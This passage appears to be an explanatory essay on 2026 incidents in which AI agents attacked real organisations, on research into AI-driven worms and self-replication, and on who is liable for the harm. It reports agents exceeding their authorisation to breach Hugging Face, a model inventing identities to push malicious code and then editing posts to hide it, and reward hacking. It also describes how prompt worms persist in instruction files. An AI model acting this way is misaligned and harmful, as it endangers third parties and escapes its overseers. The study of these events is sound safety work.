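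The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another stopped because it had no permission to damage real infrastructure, then resumed when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation in its reasoning. Some agents refused to take part. One vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it would be social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). But more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. METR found between three and six transcripts in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried.

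OpenAI's staff had seen warnings before any of this. In late May, one team noticed agents using the software store as a message board. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were doing the same thing, and the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic took the store down. Staff rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the board, and restarted the tests on 7 July.

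Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the intruder had reached its data. On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's own systems prompted a search, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. OpenAI first connected the break-in to its own agents at that point, nine days after it happened.

### Four tests with a false description

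Agents running on Anthropic's Claude models got into other organisations' systems during tests on four occasions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that one outside partner built all of these tests. The model was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

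Anthropic learned of the incidents by searching its records rather than through alarms. It disclosed three of them on 30 July, after an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts. That search had missed a batch of transcripts, and in August staff found a fourth incident while collecting transcripts to share with METR. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

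These cases are less clear than the Hugging Face case, because people had given the model a false account of where it was. If a stagehand gives an actor a loaded gun and says it is a prop, we would blame whoever loaded it, unless the actor had seen the live rounds and fired anyway. Anthropic concluded that its models were closer to the actor who had seen the rounds, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. In a follow-up test, Anthropic edited the transcript to make the setting look less like a simulation, and Mythos 5 still attacked.

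### The UK institute's test

In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government, ran a test that removes part of this difficulty, because AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet. It asked them to find a protected piece of data in two simulated networks. Seven models made 122 runs in total, with the developers' hacking filters switched off. Nobody told the agents to leave real people alone. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that such an instruction had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers and users intend.

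In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. In the worst sequence, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also left messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

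The project had no connection with the test. Red Sky Alliance, a cyber-intelligence company, says that the agent found the project in a web search and that the project's name shared a keyword with the fictional scenario. If so, a coincidence of wording determined which volunteer had to deal with the agent's invented supporters. The company says this lasted 34 hours.

AISI's security staff noticed on 28 July that data was leaving a test machine through an anonymity network, and stopped every run within an hour. The activity had begun three days earlier. AISI had general security monitoring but nothing designed to watch the test as it ran.

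The model made a large difference to the outcome:

| Model | Runs | Runs with actions against real people or organisations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Some agents reused what others had left, so the runs were not independent, and the gap between 21 and 3 per cent may overstate the difference between the two models. In some runs, a faulty task prompt also led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could not solve the challenge without going outside it. But agents also went outside the challenge in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

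### The replay

The obvious excuse for Mythos 5 is that it believed the maintainer was a character in the test. It often wrote this in its reasoning, but in August AISI could not tell how far it had understood that its actions were real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this by repeatedly running a simulation of the situation, where an attack could hurt nobody.

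The researchers could then change what the model knew. They compared replays in which nothing in the prompt settled whether the target was real with replays in which they told the model that the target was a real person unrelated to the test. If the attacks came from an honest mistake about who was real, the model should have attacked much less often when told this. AISI (2026) reports that the extra information did not lower the attack rate.

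The researchers also asked Mythos 5 what the test allowed. It often attacked in situations where, when asked, it said that an attack would harm real people. Its reasons for treating the targets as simulated were invalid. Models from other developers showed a similar but weaker pattern.

The replay really was a simulation, so a model that dismissed the sentence about a real person as part of the script would have been right, and q could equal p simply because the model did not believe that sentence. This objection weakens the replay as evidence that the model attacks people it believes are real, but it does little to support the excuse that the model thought the maintainer was simulated. The maintainer in the original test was real, and the model had reached the same conclusion there on equally poor grounds. A model that regards everyone as simulated, whatever the evidence, can still harm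 real people.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested. The attack rate alone therefore doesn't show whether they became more restrained or better at recognising a test and behaving well in it. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes in its reasoning that the situation is simulated. That seems right, because otherwise any bad behaviour could be excused if the model wrote that the situation wasn't real.

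### Three readings of the same events

Newport thinks the systems did what hacking tests are built to elicit, and a good deal of evidence supports this. OpenAI and AISI had both removed the usual filters, and some of the tasks were impossible. Agents with more room to reason were more likely to end up on OpenAI's message board. The best evidence came after the incident, when OpenAI retested its models on ExploitGym with the harness and system prompt from its commercial coding product. Their tendency to break into systems outside the exercise fell to less than one per cent of its previous level. Whoever configures an agent therefore has a great deal of influence over what it does.

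But each ExploitGym exercise is built to elicit an attack on one program through one weakness, and its instructions excluded everything else. AISI had not anticipated that an agent would deceive a maintainer. Newport's reading also doesn't easily explain why models behaved differently in the same test, and PocketOS was not running a hacking test. The hundredfold drop can also count against that reading, because if the agents needed the right prompt to stay within bounds, they already tended to leave them.

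OpenAI's records suggest that the tendency came from training. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with a particular time stamp, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent took administrator control of its machine, changed the time and received a reward for completing the task. OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model. So before the July tests, training had already reinforced bypassing restrictions when a task seemed blocked, including in work unrelated to hacking.

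Doctorow's view that such systems reproduce old hacking contests explains some of the agents' skill. It may also explain why Mythos 5 so readily treated strangers as part of the game, since nearly everything within reach in a contest is part of it. But OpenAI's agents used several weaknesses that nobody had found before, which records of old contests cannot contain. The agents also divided up work, agreed when to hold off, and began signing messages cryptographically after one had posted under another's name by mistake. The training text is also full of forums and project plans, which could explain this coordination, but a theory that draws on everything people have written is little help in predicting what an agent will do next.

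Anthropic judged its own models' conduct in the four incidents to be misaligned and said they had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) is harsher about the British test, calling the conduct there "a severe form of dishonesty". A company has little to gain from saying this about its own product, although the judgement does draw some attention away from the faulty set-up in the four earlier tests.

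This reading fits the facts that Newport has trouble explaining. It allows for one model to behave worse than another under the same conditions, and for an agent to continue after writing that it should not. But it doesn't supply a cause, since "misaligned" only means that the conduct departed from what people intended. "Reckless" usually means that somebody knew of a risk and went ahead. Mythos 5 made statements about the risk when asked, but in its written reasoning during the attacks, it denied that anyone was real, and it is unclear which of these, if either, reflects what caused its output. A general tendency also doesn't explain why some agents at OpenAI refused while others running on the same model joined in, a difference that may have come from their histories.

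The readings are largely compatible. The set-up made these events far more likely, as Newport says, and the models had probably seen much of the technique in their training text. But these points don't fully explain why Mythos 5 targeted real people in a fifth of its runs while five other models never did, so something about Mythos 5 itself must be part of the reason.

### What the operators chose

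In each of these cases, people chose the goal, provided the tools, and either granted access or left it unsecured, as with the token at PocketOS. OpenAI staff also had chances to stop the runs. To that extent, the operators resemble somewhat careless shooters.

Agents differ from guns in how the target is chosen. A shooter who hits a bystander has at least pointed the gun in some direction, whereas OpenAI's staff had assigned their agents exercises inside sandboxes, and AISI's staff had assigned theirs a made-up network. The model's output often determined how the agents acted, and in the Hugging Face and open-source maintainer cases it also determined the target.

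## How AI-driven worms spread and what tests of them found

*AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* (Azhar, 2026), published two months after the Hugging Face break-in, compares the agents behind the break-in with the Morris worm. Azeem Azhar, who writes the newsletter Exponential View, considers "today's generation of worms" more troubling than Morris's because AI models can search and recombine what people know about networks, then act on it. The attack needed an unreleased model, but Azhar expects that level of ability to cost a tenth as much within a year or two, and perhaps to run on any device. He also worries about the number of agents, because many instances of a model working together managed what a single one could not.

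Azhar quotes Anusar Farooqui, who argues that groups of agents accumulate knowledge, so their collective ability could rise sharply even if the models stopped improving. Azhar doubts that this process can continue without limit, because AI systems have so far mostly searched well and recombined existing ideas. But he thinks the risk exists whether or not a model is conscious or has a will of its own. This is the most convincing part of the comparison, because people could remove the Morris worm from a computer without first deciding whether it had intentions.

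The word "worm" fits the agents that attacked Hugging Face less well. OpenAI launched them, and METR describes them as coordinating a hack, which is different from copying themselves. An operator can shut down 1,200 agents running on its own servers, whereas Morris could not shut down his worm.

The same month, Anthropic's chief executive gave a more alarming warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei (2026) wrote that a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could have caused catastrophic damage. He worries that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could turn the whole internet into a lasting botnet, a collection of captured machines that obey whoever captured them, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Attackers can build a botnet with a worm, but they can also break into each machine from a central point. Amodei does not use the word "worm" in this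 passage or explain how the swarm would get from one machine to the next. His period runs from March to September 2027, so nobody can yet say whether he was right.

Researchers have built two kinds of AI worm. A prompt worm is text that spreads by prompt injection through other people's agents and relies on the models those agents already use. An adaptive worm is a program that breaks into machines, runs an open-weight model on some of them and uses the model's output to plan the next break-in.

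### Text that passes from agent to agent

In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built a prompt worm called Morris II, which spread between AI email assistants. When an assistant drafts a message, it looks up related emails and adds them to the model's prompt. If one of those emails contains the worm's text, the model may follow it and copy it into the outgoing message, which carries it to the next assistant. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that Morris II ran in a sandbox with simplified assistants. It also never gained lasting control of an agent, and it stopped spreading once the assistant no longer retrieved the poisoned email.

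Zhang and colleagues designed their own worm, released in March 2026, to overcome these limits. They tested it on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to chat services. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active instances in April 2026. Each agent reads a set of instruction files whenever it starts, and it has permission to edit them. The worm's text contains a request to add steps to these files. If the agent complies, it carries out those steps at every later start, and an added rule makes it send the same text to other agents in its group chats. The worm relies on the model giving a stranger's message much the same weight as one from the owner, not on a flaw in the computer's software.

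In each trial, the researchers infected one agent by hand and left it to infect a second. They counted a trial as a success only if the text entered the second agent's instructions, the steps ran after a restart and the agent passed the text on. They tried three routes (a web page, an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace and a direct message), three payloads and five models, with 50 trials of each combination. Of the 2,250 trials, 63 per cent succeeded.

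| Model running the second agent | Success at the first attempt | Success after up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% |

Repeating the request made the worm more successful with every model. The worm succeeded in 82 per cent of trials through the add-on, compared with 55 per cent through direct messages and 51 per cent through web pages. Agents running on Kimi-K2.5 often saved the worm's text and then refused to execute its commands after a restart. Some of them still passed the text on, and Zhang and colleagues call these agents "asymptomatic carriers". In a separate set of 90 trials, no agent removed the worm's text from its instructions over five restarts.

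The researchers also followed 90 chains of infection for up to five hops. Chains that used the add-on lasted 4.8 hops on average, those that used a web page lasted 4.1, and those that used direct messages lasted 3.0. A model rewords a direct message at every hop, and after a few hops, an order from a coordinator had become a suggestion from a colleague. Web pages and add-ons stay the same however many agents read them. Some of the chains might have continued past the fifth hop, where the researchers stopped following them.

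All the agents ran on one physical computer and exchanged messages through a simulated chat channel. The channel had no people who might notice a strange request, and no ordinary traffic that might distract the model from it. The agents used OpenClaw's default settings, and switching on its built-in sandbox stopped the worm completely. Zhang and colleagues expect a real outbreak to be slower, with a lower success rate at each hop. They also adapted the worm to Hermes Agent, a separately developed program with a security scanner for add-ons. The worm succeeded in 57 per cent of 60 trials on Hermes Agent, compared with 91 per cent for the add-on route on OpenClaw with the same model.

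In May, Zha and Wang tested whether a prompt worm can cross from one agent program to another (*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, 2026). They used three open-source programs, which they do not name because the developers are still dealing with the weaknesses. The worm's text ended up in a file that the agent checks on a schedule for work to do, so nobody had to click or type anything after the first message. The worm infected a chain of three agents in each program, and then a chain of three that crossed between programs. They compared two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, and both followed the worm's instructions every time.

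Zha and Wang also found a partial remedy for the fading that Zhang and colleagues had seen. They had one language model write versions of the worm's text, a second summarise and paraphrase them, and a third judge whether the instructions had survived. The selected versions kept more of their meaning than ordinary ones. But the chain had only three agents, and the two models were small and no longer new in 2026. They have left detailed measurements and a wider comparison of models for a later version of the paper. They write that every agent within reach could be infected within minutes if the agents check their files often enough, but they extrapolate this from the short chains.

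Prompt worms complicate the argument that an agent is like a gun because its owner agreed to run it. The owner of an infected agent installed the harness and granted the permissions, but the agent is now using those permissions for a stranger, and nobody had to break into the machine to make that happen.

### Contacts multiplied by chance

Whether a worm dies out or takes off depends on its reproduction number, R, the average number of new infections that one infected machine or agent causes. In the simplest case,

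R = c × p,

where c is the number of others that an infected machine contacts before somebody cleans it, and p is the chance that a contact leads to an infection.

Suppose a hypothetical worm contacts 20 machines from each one it infects, with a 4 per cent chance of infecting each. Each infected machine then infects an average of R = 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 others. The first machine therefore leads to an average of 0.8 infections in the next generation, 0.64 in the one after, then 0.512, and so on. The average outbreak, counting the first machine, is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 machines.

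If the chance rises to 6 per cent, R becomes 1.2 and the sum has no limit. The 25th generation alone would average about 95 machines. Runaway growth is now possible but far from certain, because with independent contacts about two in three outbreaks that begin with one machine would die out by luck, usually when the first few machines infected too few others. When R is just above 1, a small improvement in defence can bring it below 1, whereas halving an R of 4 still leaves a growing outbreak.

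Zhang and colleagues estimate R for AgentWorm by assuming that every infected agent contacts five others per round of conversation. This gives 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 with Minimax-M2.5 and 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 with Kimi-K2.5. They measured the success rates of 84 and 40 per cent in their trials, but did not measure the number of contacts. These estimates are infections per round, so an agent that stays infected for many rounds will cause more. The success rates also exclude the asymptomatic carriers, which spread the worm too. But the chance of infection is probably lower outside the testbed, where people can see the messages.

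The researchers then project the spread over 40,000 agents. If owners clean 5 per cent of infected agents in each round, the infected share settles at 95 to 97 per cent, depending on the model, and if they clean half, it settles between 37 and 58 per cent. But if owners clean half and each agent has only one contact per round, a worm with the average success rate of 63 per cent dies out. The calculation assumes that all agents are equally well connected and run the same model. It is most useful for showing how much the spread depends on the number of contacts, which the researchers had to assume.

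### A worm that plans each break-in

A conventional worm, such as Morris's, has a fixed list of ways into a machine, and administrators can stop it by repairing the flaws on that list. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm without such a list and tested it on an isolated network. Their paper, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, appeared in June and omits many details that would help somebody build another.

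The worm is an AI agent whose harness divides the work into finding machines, breaking into one, and installing a copy of the worm there. For each target, the harness prompts the model to suggest a likely weakness and a plan. If an attempt fails, the harness includes the result in later prompts, and after several failures it moves on to another idea. A captured machine with a suitable graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most language models, can run the model locally. Copies of the worm on machines without a suitable GPU send their prompts to a machine that has one.

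The test network imitated a company's, with 33 virtual machines running Linux, Windows and the software of small connected devices. In each of 15 trials, the researchers started one copy of the worm and left it alone for seven days. The worm used an unnamed open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. On average, the worm identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. The longest line of descent was seven generations. The paper puts the share of the network that the worm took control of at 73.8 per cent, but that figure is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 weaknesses. As a share of the 33 machines, it is 70 per cent.

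The worm succeeded in 44 per cent of its attempts to take over a machine. In two thirds of the failures, the model had found the right weakness and a suitable technique, but the attack code was faulty. Repeated attempts made up for these failures, because a machine that had resisted one copy of the worm could be attacked later by another. The worm also succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts using weaknesses that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended. The harness supplied the public descriptions of these weaknesses. Repairing the flaw that let the worm into one machine would protect the next from a conventional worm, but not from this one, because it can use a different flaw.

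The network was much easier to attack than a real one. Each machine had at least one planted flaw, every machine could reach every other, and none had antivirus or similar software. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an outside assessment from August, says the experiment is stronger evidence that such a worm can adapt than that it can work unnoticed. It adds that patching and isolating infected machines would still cut off the worm's routes.

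The worm was also slow. It took about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. WannaCry, a conventional worm, encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers within days in 2017. The number of copies grew roughly linearly at first and then levelled off, rather than accelerating as expected when R is well above 1. The copies may have run short of easy targets on such a small network, so the experiment is weak evidence about R on a large one.

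The worm's spread depended heavily on the planted flaws, as a rough calculation shows. If only one machine in 20 had a usable flaw, and the worm got onto 62 per cent of those, as in the experiment (20.4 of 33), the chance of infection per contact would be 0.05 × 0.62, or 3.1 per cent. A copy would then have to try about 32 machines to cause one new infection. A conventional worm could do that easily, but an adaptive worm that spends hours on each machine would give defenders a fair chance of finding it before it infected another. Faster chips and better models will shorten that time.

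### Models that installed copies on other machines

In May 2026 Palisade Research, an American research organisation, reported that agents could break into a machine and install a working copy of an agent there. The agent had to find and exploit a flaw in a web application, extract login details and set up a server with a model, the harness and the original prompt. The copy could then do the same to another machine.

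| Model running the agent | Model installed on the new machine | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | The same model | 6–19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | The same model | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | A Qwen model | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A Qwen model | 81% |

The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains the second column. Qwen models are open-weight, so a Qwen agent can copy its own parameters. Claude and GPT agents can't access theirs, which stay on the developer's servers, so the researchers had them install Qwen instead. The highest figure in the table is therefore for an agent that installed Qwen rather than a copy of itself, and the new agent would presumably be less successful at the next break-in than the one that installed it.

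Palisade also published a simulator, in which Opus produced 13,000 copies within twelve hours. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets, whereas the limited supply was the main obstacle in the calculation above.

Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) described the study as reportedly the first known demonstration of autonomous AI self-replication, which is true only in a narrow sense. Guan and colleagues cite earlier work, including a March 2025 paper by Xudong Pan and others whose title refers to self-replication "with no human intervention". The earlier experiments tested whether an agent could copy itself in a controlled setting, whereas Palisade's agents had to break into the machine first.

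Palisade's prompt told the agents to copy themselves, so the study measures whether they can do it, not whether they tend to do it. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes experts who were less concerned about AI getting out of control than about criminals using agents to automate known hacking techniques.

RepliBench, a set of tests from AISI, provides a stricter standard. It lists four things that an agent would need to do in order to replicate outside a laboratory:

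- obtain its own parameters;
- install itself on new machines;
- acquire money or computing power to run the copies;
- keep its access and avoid coming back under human control for long periods.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters for free. An agent running on a closed model would have to steal them from the company that made it, which remains a serious obstacle. Palisade's agents managed the installation, and Guan's worm took computing power from its victims. There is much less evidence that a worm can evade detection and removal, because Guan and colleagues deliberately gave theirs no means of hiding and nobody on their test network was trying to remove it.

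### Whether a model is too large to travel

Size is an obvious objection to the worm comparison. A conventional worm is a small program that runs on almost any machine of the right type, but a language model is a large file that needs expensive hardware. At the common precision of two bytes per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes, and one with 122 billion takes up 244. Sending 54 gigabytes over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes 72 minutes, and the receiving machine then needs enough memory to run the model at a useful speed. Guan and colleagues agree that the leading commercial models are too large to build into self-contained malware.

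Their worm gets around the problem by sending the model to only some machines. In the test network, 5 of the 33 machines counted as having a GPU. An infected printer or camera just needs enough computing power to run the harness and send prompts to a machine that runs the model. If defenders disconnect every machine that runs the model, the remaining copies of the worm can't plan, but disconnecting only some of those machines won't stop it.

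The main experiment did not fully test a worm that runs entirely on stolen hardware. The researchers had 30 GPUs and wanted to run several networks at once, so all copies of the worm shared a pool of GPUs that was available from the start. In a separate test with GPUs attached to the target machines, the worm installed both itself and a working model in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8 per cent). The evidence for such a worm therefore combines two experiments, one on spreading and one on installing the model. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the shared pool may have made the worm appear to spread faster than it otherwise would.

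Models are also becoming easier to carry. Azhar runs a compressed Qwen model on a Mac in 8 gigabytes of memory, which many ordinary computers have, and he estimates that it performs roughly 92 per cent as well as a full-size Qwen model. But that figure measures general performance, and one misplaced quotation mark can make an attack fail. Faulty code was already the adaptive worm's main weakness when it used a model that needed a data-centre GPU, so it might do considerably worse with a compressed one.

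In earlier evaluations, models of this size had seemed too weak to be much of a threat. Guan and colleagues attribute their different result to their harness, which gives the model technical facts it lacks, such as how to exploit a known flaw. The objection is therefore fairly weak for attacks on known flaws, which Guan and colleagues note are most real attacks. It still stands for agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face, which used unknown flaws and an unreleased model. Agents that can travel are currently weaker than those that can't, but if Azhar is right about costs, they will reach the others' present level within a year or two.

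### Who supplied the copying

People built and released every worm in these experiments and intended it to spread, though the model's output determined how the worm got into each machine. Zhang and colleagues wrote AgentWorm's text, including the instruction to pass it on. Palisade's agents copied themselves because Palisade had instructed them to in the prompt. Guan and colleagues' model made so many mistakes when installing itself that they wrote special tools for the job. With those tools, it copied itself to 88 per cent of the machines it had taken over.

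Most agents, including the folder agent, have no such instruction or tools, which is the main reason the comparison fails for them. The experiments are good evidence of what somebody could build with an open-weight model, but much weaker evidence that an agent doing ordinary work would turn into a worm.

Even without a special copying tool, an agent that can run general commands could write its own copying program. Guan's worm was not told to improve itself, but several times it rewrote parts of its own code after a failure, sometimes to get past a machine's security controls. An agent might also copy itself if that helped with some other task. None of these studies tested how often that happens, because copying was part of the assigned task in all of them.

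The Hugging Face case comes closest to spread that nobody designed. A plan passed from agent to agent on the message board, much as a prompt worm does, but it wasn't a program. The messages contained no instruction to reproduce them, and each agent that joined was already running. Farooqui's point about accumulated knowledge applies well to this kind of spread, which doesn't require new copies of anything.

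No confirmed case of a self-spreading AI worm outside a laboratory appears to be public as of early December 2026. Criminals and spies do use agents. Guan and colleagues cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which Claude Code did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People still intervened at four to six important decisions in each campaign. They used the agent to break in, and nothing in that account suggests that it copied itself. The absence of a confirmed worm is only mildly reassuring, because the adaptive kind has been publicly known for just six months and investigators might mistake a well-hidden one for an ordinary attack.

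Amodei's botnet would have to go far beyond anything in these tests. The adaptive worm needed a week to spread to about 20 machines that researchers had made vulnerable and left undefended. But it ran on a much weaker model than the swarm he has in mind, and a worm can do great damage without much intelligence. NotPetya, a conventional worm, caused more than $10 billion in damage in 2017. If the swarm's model ran on the developer's servers, the developer could cut it off after noticing the attack, though OpenAI took nine days to notice in its case. To survive being cut off, the swarm would need to move its model onto captured machines with enough computing power to run it, and no experiment has yet shown an agent doing this with a model of that size.

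## Who answers for the harm

The slogan "guns don't kill people, people do" is a claim about responsibility. It rests on what philosophers call the neutrality of tools, the view that objects have no purposes or values of their own, so any blame belongs to people. The American philosopher of technology Joseph Pitt defended this view in a 2014 essay named after the slogan. In the case of the agent that deleted the wrong budget file, this view implies that the software is not to blame, and it seems to put the blame on the user who asked for a tidy folder.

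But even if a tool is neutral and any values it reflects come from people, that doesn't settle which people. OpenAI had trained its research model to be persistent, and if that persistence helped to cause the break-in at Hugging Face, the people who trained it share the blame. Blaming only the user also assumes that the maker's decisions didn't affect what the tool did. This is nearly true of a rifle that shoots straight, but much less true of a model whose training favours some outputs over others.

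The French sociologist Bruno Latour rejected both the slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people" and its opposite, that guns kill people. In *On Technical Mediation* (1994), he argued that a person holding a gun is a different actor from either the person or the gun alone. Someone who only wanted to hurt an enemy may end up killing if they have a gun, and the gun is also different once someone takes it out of a drawer and holds it. Latour therefore attributed the act to the person and the gun together. He later counted anything that makes a difference to events as an actor, even a hammer or a basket, according to the summary in Timaite and Castelle's *Agents without Agency*.

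Latour's account arguably fits agents better than guns. With an agent, a user who wants to remove duplicate files becomes a user who deletes a file they need, and the change of goal is visible in the model's output. But the account doesn't help much in deciding who should pay for the lost file. Timaite and Castelle cite the sociologist Monica Casper's objection that attributing agency to things can deflect attention from human power and accountability. In their own view, agency is a status that people grant to one another and sometimes to machines, not a quantity inside a system. They think companies have an incentive to persuade the public that models have agency, since blame could then shift from the company to an opaque network. A judge could accept Latour's description of the combination and still make its human members pay, because only they have money.

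### Protecting the maker

In the United States, the slogan has something close to legal force. After cities and shooting victims sued gun companies in the 1990s, Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act in 2005. The Act blocks most civil suits against gun makers and sellers over harm from the criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun.

The law has several exceptions. A victim can sue a seller who supplied a gun to a person likely to misuse it, or a company that caused the harm by knowingly breaking a law on selling or marketing guns. Buyers can sue for breach of contract or warranty. Anyone injured by a defect in a gun's design or manufacture can sue if the gun was in normal use, but if a deliberate criminal act caused it to fire, the law treats that act as the only cause. Narrower exceptions allow suits against sellers convicted of supplying a gun for a crime, and enforcement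 by the attorney general. Families of children and staff killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School relied on the marketing exception when they sued Remington, which made the rifle, and they settled for $73 million in 2022. In 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's attempt to hold gun makers liable for illegal sales by dealers.

A similar law for AI would protect a developer when a criminal uses an agent to extort money from a hospital. It would offer much less protection in the Hugging Face case, because no person misused the model there. The Act protects gun makers when criminals use their guns to cause harm, but if a gun goes off without anyone pulling the trigger, its owner can sue over the defect. An agent that attacks a company its operator never mentioned looks more like that defective gun than like one used by a murderer. The gun comparison therefore gives the developer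 no defence in the cases that have caused most alarm.

Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), filed in February, would create a different kind of shield by protecting the developer of an advanced model from liability for "critical harms" unless the developer caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, or else accept the European Union's safety requirements or make a suitable agreement with a federal agency. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), critical harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and property damage of at least $1 billion. The bill would therefore have made no difference to any of the incidents of 2026 described so far. It would matter most in a disaster, when victims would have to prove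 recklessness if the company had published the required documents.

### "Rogue" as an excuse

The same comparison can also work against the maker, because a company cannot blame an agent that is only a tool. Higgins makes this argument about the word "rogue", which in his view implies that a system independently decided to do something prohibited. His main examples are incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. Its agents were doing routine data collection, and when they had trouble getting the data from websites, some used hacking techniques and reached Australian and US government databases. Higgins sees no sign that OpenAI had forbidden this, and thinks the company could have prevented it by telling the agents not to enter private servers. He also objects to OpenAI's statement that its agents had sent data to outside services "when they shouldn't have", because the grammar puts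 the agents at fault.

In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, the philosopher of technology Wasserziehr argues that humanising AI systems makes it easier for their creators to dodge responsibility.

Higgins is right about the excuse, but his remedy is too simple. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did have restrictions, and some went ahead after acknowledging them, which comes fairly close to rogue behaviour by his own definition. That does not help OpenAI, because a product that disregards its instructions is worse than one that follows bad instructions from customers. A company that calls its agent rogue is therefore admitting to something rather like a defect.

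Calling an elephant "rogue" does not excuse its keeper. Common-law courts generally hold the keeper of a wild animal strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness, for harm that results from its dangerous nature. The owner of a domestic animal is traditionally liable only if they had reason to know that it was dangerous. Even under the second rule, a company that has published a report on its own agents' break-ins would struggle to avoid liability, because the report shows that it had reason to know of the danger.

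### Ferguson on tools and toolmakers

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he accused AI companies of describing agents as if they were human to escape liability for outcomes the companies had caused. He said that when somebody tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan calls this the administration's clearest message so far on liability for autonomous agents. Ferguson wanted no new laws until the existing ones had proved insufficient. Within days, there were reports that the FTC had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR.

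*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports a stronger claim that Ferguson made at the same event. Ferguson said that when companies had described a system as out of human control, audit trails later showed that the system had followed its instructions. The transcripts from the Hugging Face case contradict this, because the agents there ignored their instructions about how to do the task. Ferguson's conclusion doesn't depend on this claim, since a company can be responsible for a tool that doesn't follow instructions.

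Two years earlier, Ferguson had used the same idea of a tool to defend an AI company. Rytr sold a writing service with more than 40 functions, including one that drafted customer reviews from a few keywords. For $29 a month, a subscriber could generate unlimited reviews. In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr of supplying the means to deceive consumers, and the company settled by agreeing to drop the review function. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) objected that the complaint did not identify a single published false review. He argued that if possible misuse were enough for liability, the makers of pencils, paper and printers would be liable too.

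His alternative rule comes from older cases. Selling a product with no real use except deception is unlawful in itself. One example is the punch boards that companies once made for illegal lotteries. If a product has both lawful and unlawful uses, its supplier is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use it to break the law. A clockmaker that licensed its famous name to a dealer was liable because it knew the dealer was deceiving customers but did nothing about it. Ferguson also cited Supreme Court copyright cases. The maker of Betamax video recorders was not liable for viewers who copied programmes illegally, since the machines had substantial lawful uses. The makers of the file-sharing program Grokster were liable because they had distributed it intending to promote infringement.

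The FTC cancelled the Rytr order in December 2025, after Ferguson had become its chairman. MLex's *US FTC sets aside Rytr order, says it unduly burdens AI innovation* (2025) quotes the head of the agency's consumer protection bureau as saying that condemning a technology because of potential misuse was inconsistent with the law. Mondaq's *No More Rytr's Block* concludes that the FTC now largely rejects liability for suppliers of neutral tools.

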